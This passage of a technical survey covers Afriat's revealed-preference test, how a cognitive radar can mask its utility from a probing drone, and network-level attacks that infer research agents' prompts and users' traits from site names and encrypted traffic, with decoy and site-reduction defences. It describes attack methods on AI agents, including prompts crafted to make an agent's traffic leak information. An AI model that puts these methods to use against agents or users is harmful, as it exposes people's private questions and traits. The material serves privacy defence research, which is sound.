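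Afriat's theorem, a result from 1967, turns this idea into a complete test. A set of probes and responses fits some utility function exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of responses k and s,

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ · (αₖ · βₛ − αₖ · βₖ)

Here φₖ stands for the utility of response k, and λₖ for the extra utility that a slightly larger budget would have brought. A linear program can check whether such numbers exist. If they do, each solution gives a utility function that fits the data, so the drone ends up with a set of candidates. Unlike IRL in a Markov decision process, the test doesn't require transition probabilities.

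### Shrinking the margin

If the radar's true utility has diminishing returns, it satisfies Afriat's inequalities, and its margin measures how comfortably it does so. A drone that wants a single estimate will probably pick a candidate near the middle of the set, so a true utility with a large margin is easy to find. Krishnamurthy therefore has the radar change its responses until its true utility only just passes the test. If βₖ* is the honest response to probe k, the radar solves

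minimise Σ [U(βₖ*) − U(βₖ)]

subject to αₖ · βₖ ≤ 1 for every k, and margin(β) ≤ (1 − η) · margin(β*)

The masking coefficient, η, runs from 0 for honest responses to 1 for a margin of zero. The margin constraint is not convex, so the solver may find only a local optimum.

Suppose the drone uses the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the radar's utility is √β₁ + √β₂. The honest responses are (0.67, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.67), which buy more precision where it is cheap. Both have the same utility, λ is 0.61, and each response would have cost 1.5 under the other probe. The margin is therefore 0.61 × (1.5 − 1) ≈ 0.31. If the radar treats the two probes symmetrically, masking has these effects:

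| η | Response to the first probe | Margin | Lost utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.31 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (0.47, 0.26) | 0.15 | 1.9% |
| 0.75 | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.08 | 3.7% |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0 | 5.7% |

(For altered responses, the published formula gives a different λ for each part of the movement. The table uses the larger one, which makes masking harder.)

Halving the margin accounts for only a third of the total loss, because utility changes little near its maximum. At η = 1, the radar responds in the same way however the drone manoeuvres. These responses still pass Afriat's test, since a radar whose only goal was to make both measurements equally precise would respond this way too. The drone can still conclude that the radar has a goal, but it is likely to infer the wrong one.

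### How much does masking hide?

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, simulated a radar that answered 50 random probes, each with four parts. The radar lost more utility as η rose. They call the loss small, but they show it only as curves and give no percentages. (One paragraph of their paper also describes η the wrong way round, contrary to its formula.)

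They report that masking a utility made of squares took about a tenth of the change in responses needed to mask one made of square roots. This comparison means little, because squares have increasing returns and can violate Afriat's inequalities before any masking. For example, if the price of precision halves and the radar buys 2 units instead of 1, its utility rises from 1 to 4, but the inequality allows at most 3.

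It is also unclear which inequality sets the margin. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) uses the one closest to failing, while Krishnamurthy's formula, read literally, uses the one furthest from failing. Both definitions give the same margin in the example above, but they could give very different margins over 50 probes. Under the first definition, the radar could shrink the margin just by making two of its responses more alike, and the drone would still have 48 honest responses.

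If the drone's measurements are noisy, even an honest radar's responses may fail the test. The drone therefore calculates how far it must relax the inequalities for the responses to pass, and decides that the radar has no utility function if this relaxation exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that it wrongly rejects a radar that has a utility function at most, say, 5% of the time. The radar tries to make the relaxation needed for its true utility exceed this threshold as often as possible. In Pattanayak and colleagues' simulations, the radar succeeded more often when it gave masking more weight, but again lost more utility.

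However, the drone can't run this version of the test, because it doesn't know the radar's true utility. Its own test considers every possible utility, and the 5% limit still applies if any of them fits the masked responses. Some utility always fits a constant response, so the drone would recognise a fully masked radar as having a goal at least 95% of the time.

A radar's operator may also want to hide its resources. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary knows what the radar is maximising and tries to infer its power budget. The radar disguises the budget by planning with slightly different limits. In a simulation with 100 probes, stronger masking required limits further from the true budget. A radar with a hard power limit could do this only by using less power than it has.

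These methods assume that the radar sees the whole batch of probes before it chooses any response, whereas a real radar has to react to each manoeuvre as it happens. They also assume that the radar knows which inference algorithm the adversary uses and that the adversary does not suspect masking. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) and both 2022 papers left suspicious adversaries to future work. A drone that knew the method and η could look for a utility whose masked responses match the ones it recorded.

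### What a research agent's traffic reveals

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, study agents that run on the user's own computer and search the web to answer a question. An internet provider can't read the pages an agent loads, but it can usually see the names of the sites. A research agent typically visits 70 to 140 of them per question, which gives the provider a lot of evidence. The attack works as follows:

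1. The adversary runs a similar agent on public questions and records which sites it visits for each.
2. It shows a language model five of these questions with their lists of sites.
3. It gives the model the list of sites from the target's agent and asks what the question was.

Another language model then graded how similar each guess was to the real question, from 0 to 1. On 20 test questions, GPT-4o's guesses scored 0.77 for purpose, 0.74 for the kind of source needed, and 0.52 for specific subject. Even when the adversary saw only 2% of the sites, the score for purpose was 0.35. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, scored only 0.57 for subject, so a stronger model may not recover much more from the same list.

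An adversary who watches for longer learns more about the user. Jeong and colleagues simulated a week of questions from invented people, each with 32 recorded traits. After seven sessions, the adversary typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, compared with 6 to 10 after three sessions. Some of the highest scores were for having health insurance (0.98) and being a military veteran (0.90). An adversary who assumed that everyone is insured and nobody is a veteran would often be right without seeing any traffic, so these scores may overstate what the traffic reveals.

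### Decoy questions and fewer sites

One of Jeong and colleagues' defences sends decoy questions along with the real one. For example, a language model might pair a question about Swahili food with one about Italian food. The agent researches both, but the user sees only the answer to the real question. In the other defence, the agent uses fewer sites, or general ones such as Wikipedia that people use for many purposes.

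| Defence | Purpose score | Subject score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.52 | – |
| 1 decoy | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1 extra research run |
| 3 decoys | 0.65 | 0.42 | 3 extra research runs |
| 5 decoys | 0.57 | 0.40 | 5 extra research runs |
| 10% of sites | 0.61 | 0.40 | Report rated 8.54 instead of 8.55 |
| 2% of sites | 0.35 | 0.28 | Report rated 7.65 instead of 8.55 |

Using a tenth of the sites protected the user about as well as adding one decoy did, and it barely changed a language model's rating of the report. Using fewer sites should also make the agent faster, while five decoys could require about six times as much traffic and computation. Jeong and colleagues measured only part of the decoys' overhead. With 20 test questions, small differences, such as the one between one decoy and three, may be due to chance.

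Decoys that seem to come from a person with different traits can also disguise the user's own traits. Such decoys lowered the median score for occupational traits from 0.90 to 0.68, but they reduced the score for demographic traits by only 8% and had no effect on the score for behavioural traits.

The attack assumes that the user has no VPN or other service that hides site names. Jeong and colleagues consider such services the only robust protection, although a VPN provider could carry out the attack itself. Search engines receive more than site names. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), the observer reads the agent's search queries, which may contain details the agent found in private files.

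### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

An adversary can learn which agent a person is using even without the names of the sites. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the encrypted traffic between users and agents that run on a company's servers. An agent that makes images, for instance, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. Given only the number and size of packets over time, a neural network identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents a person was using.

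The choice of agents can in turn suggest the user's occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and let the adversary name three, so random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time. The adversary's guesses included it for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real users, the figure was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred to use.

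These attacks work best on behaviour that resembles their training data. *SkillWatermark* (2026) argues that users can ask almost anything, so an attack trained on a fixed set of questions may fail on new ones.

An agent's operator can add dummy packets, send data in batches or make its timing more regular, but these defenses use more bandwidth or cause delays. Zhang and colleagues leave a full comparison of them to future work. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that rewording prompts reduced an adversary's accuracy at identifying the underlying language model from 93.2% to 69.5%. It also warns that disguising one feature, such as packet size, is not enough, because the attacks combine many features.

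### What planning theory could add

Decoy questions hide the real question much as an agent can hide its real task by completing several, so that an observer can't tell which one matters. If five decoys were indistinguishable from the real question, an adversary could pick the real one only one time in six. But the defence uses decoys that resemble the real question, so they may still reveal its general topic. For example, someone who asks about depression gains little privacy from decoys about other mental health problems.

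An adversary who knows about the decoys could also sort the traffic by question and watch for subjects that recur. A safer design would use a fixed group of questions and research all of them whenever the user asks any one. The traffic would then look much the same whichever question was real, although the adversary would still learn that the real question was in the group.

The defences also don't calculate how much each visit would reveal to the adversary. A planner could choose sites that leave the adversary as uncertain as possible while keeping the report's quality above a minimum, as the entropy methods do with an agent's return. It would need a model of how the adversary interprets lists of sites, and the operator could build that model the same way as the attack. None of the studies above tests such a planner.

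An adversary that interferes with the agent is a harder problem. In *SkillWatermark*, the adversary uses harmless-looking prompts to create patterns in the agent's traffic that carry information. Like the drone that probes a radar, this adversary doesn't have to wait for the agent to reveal something by chance.
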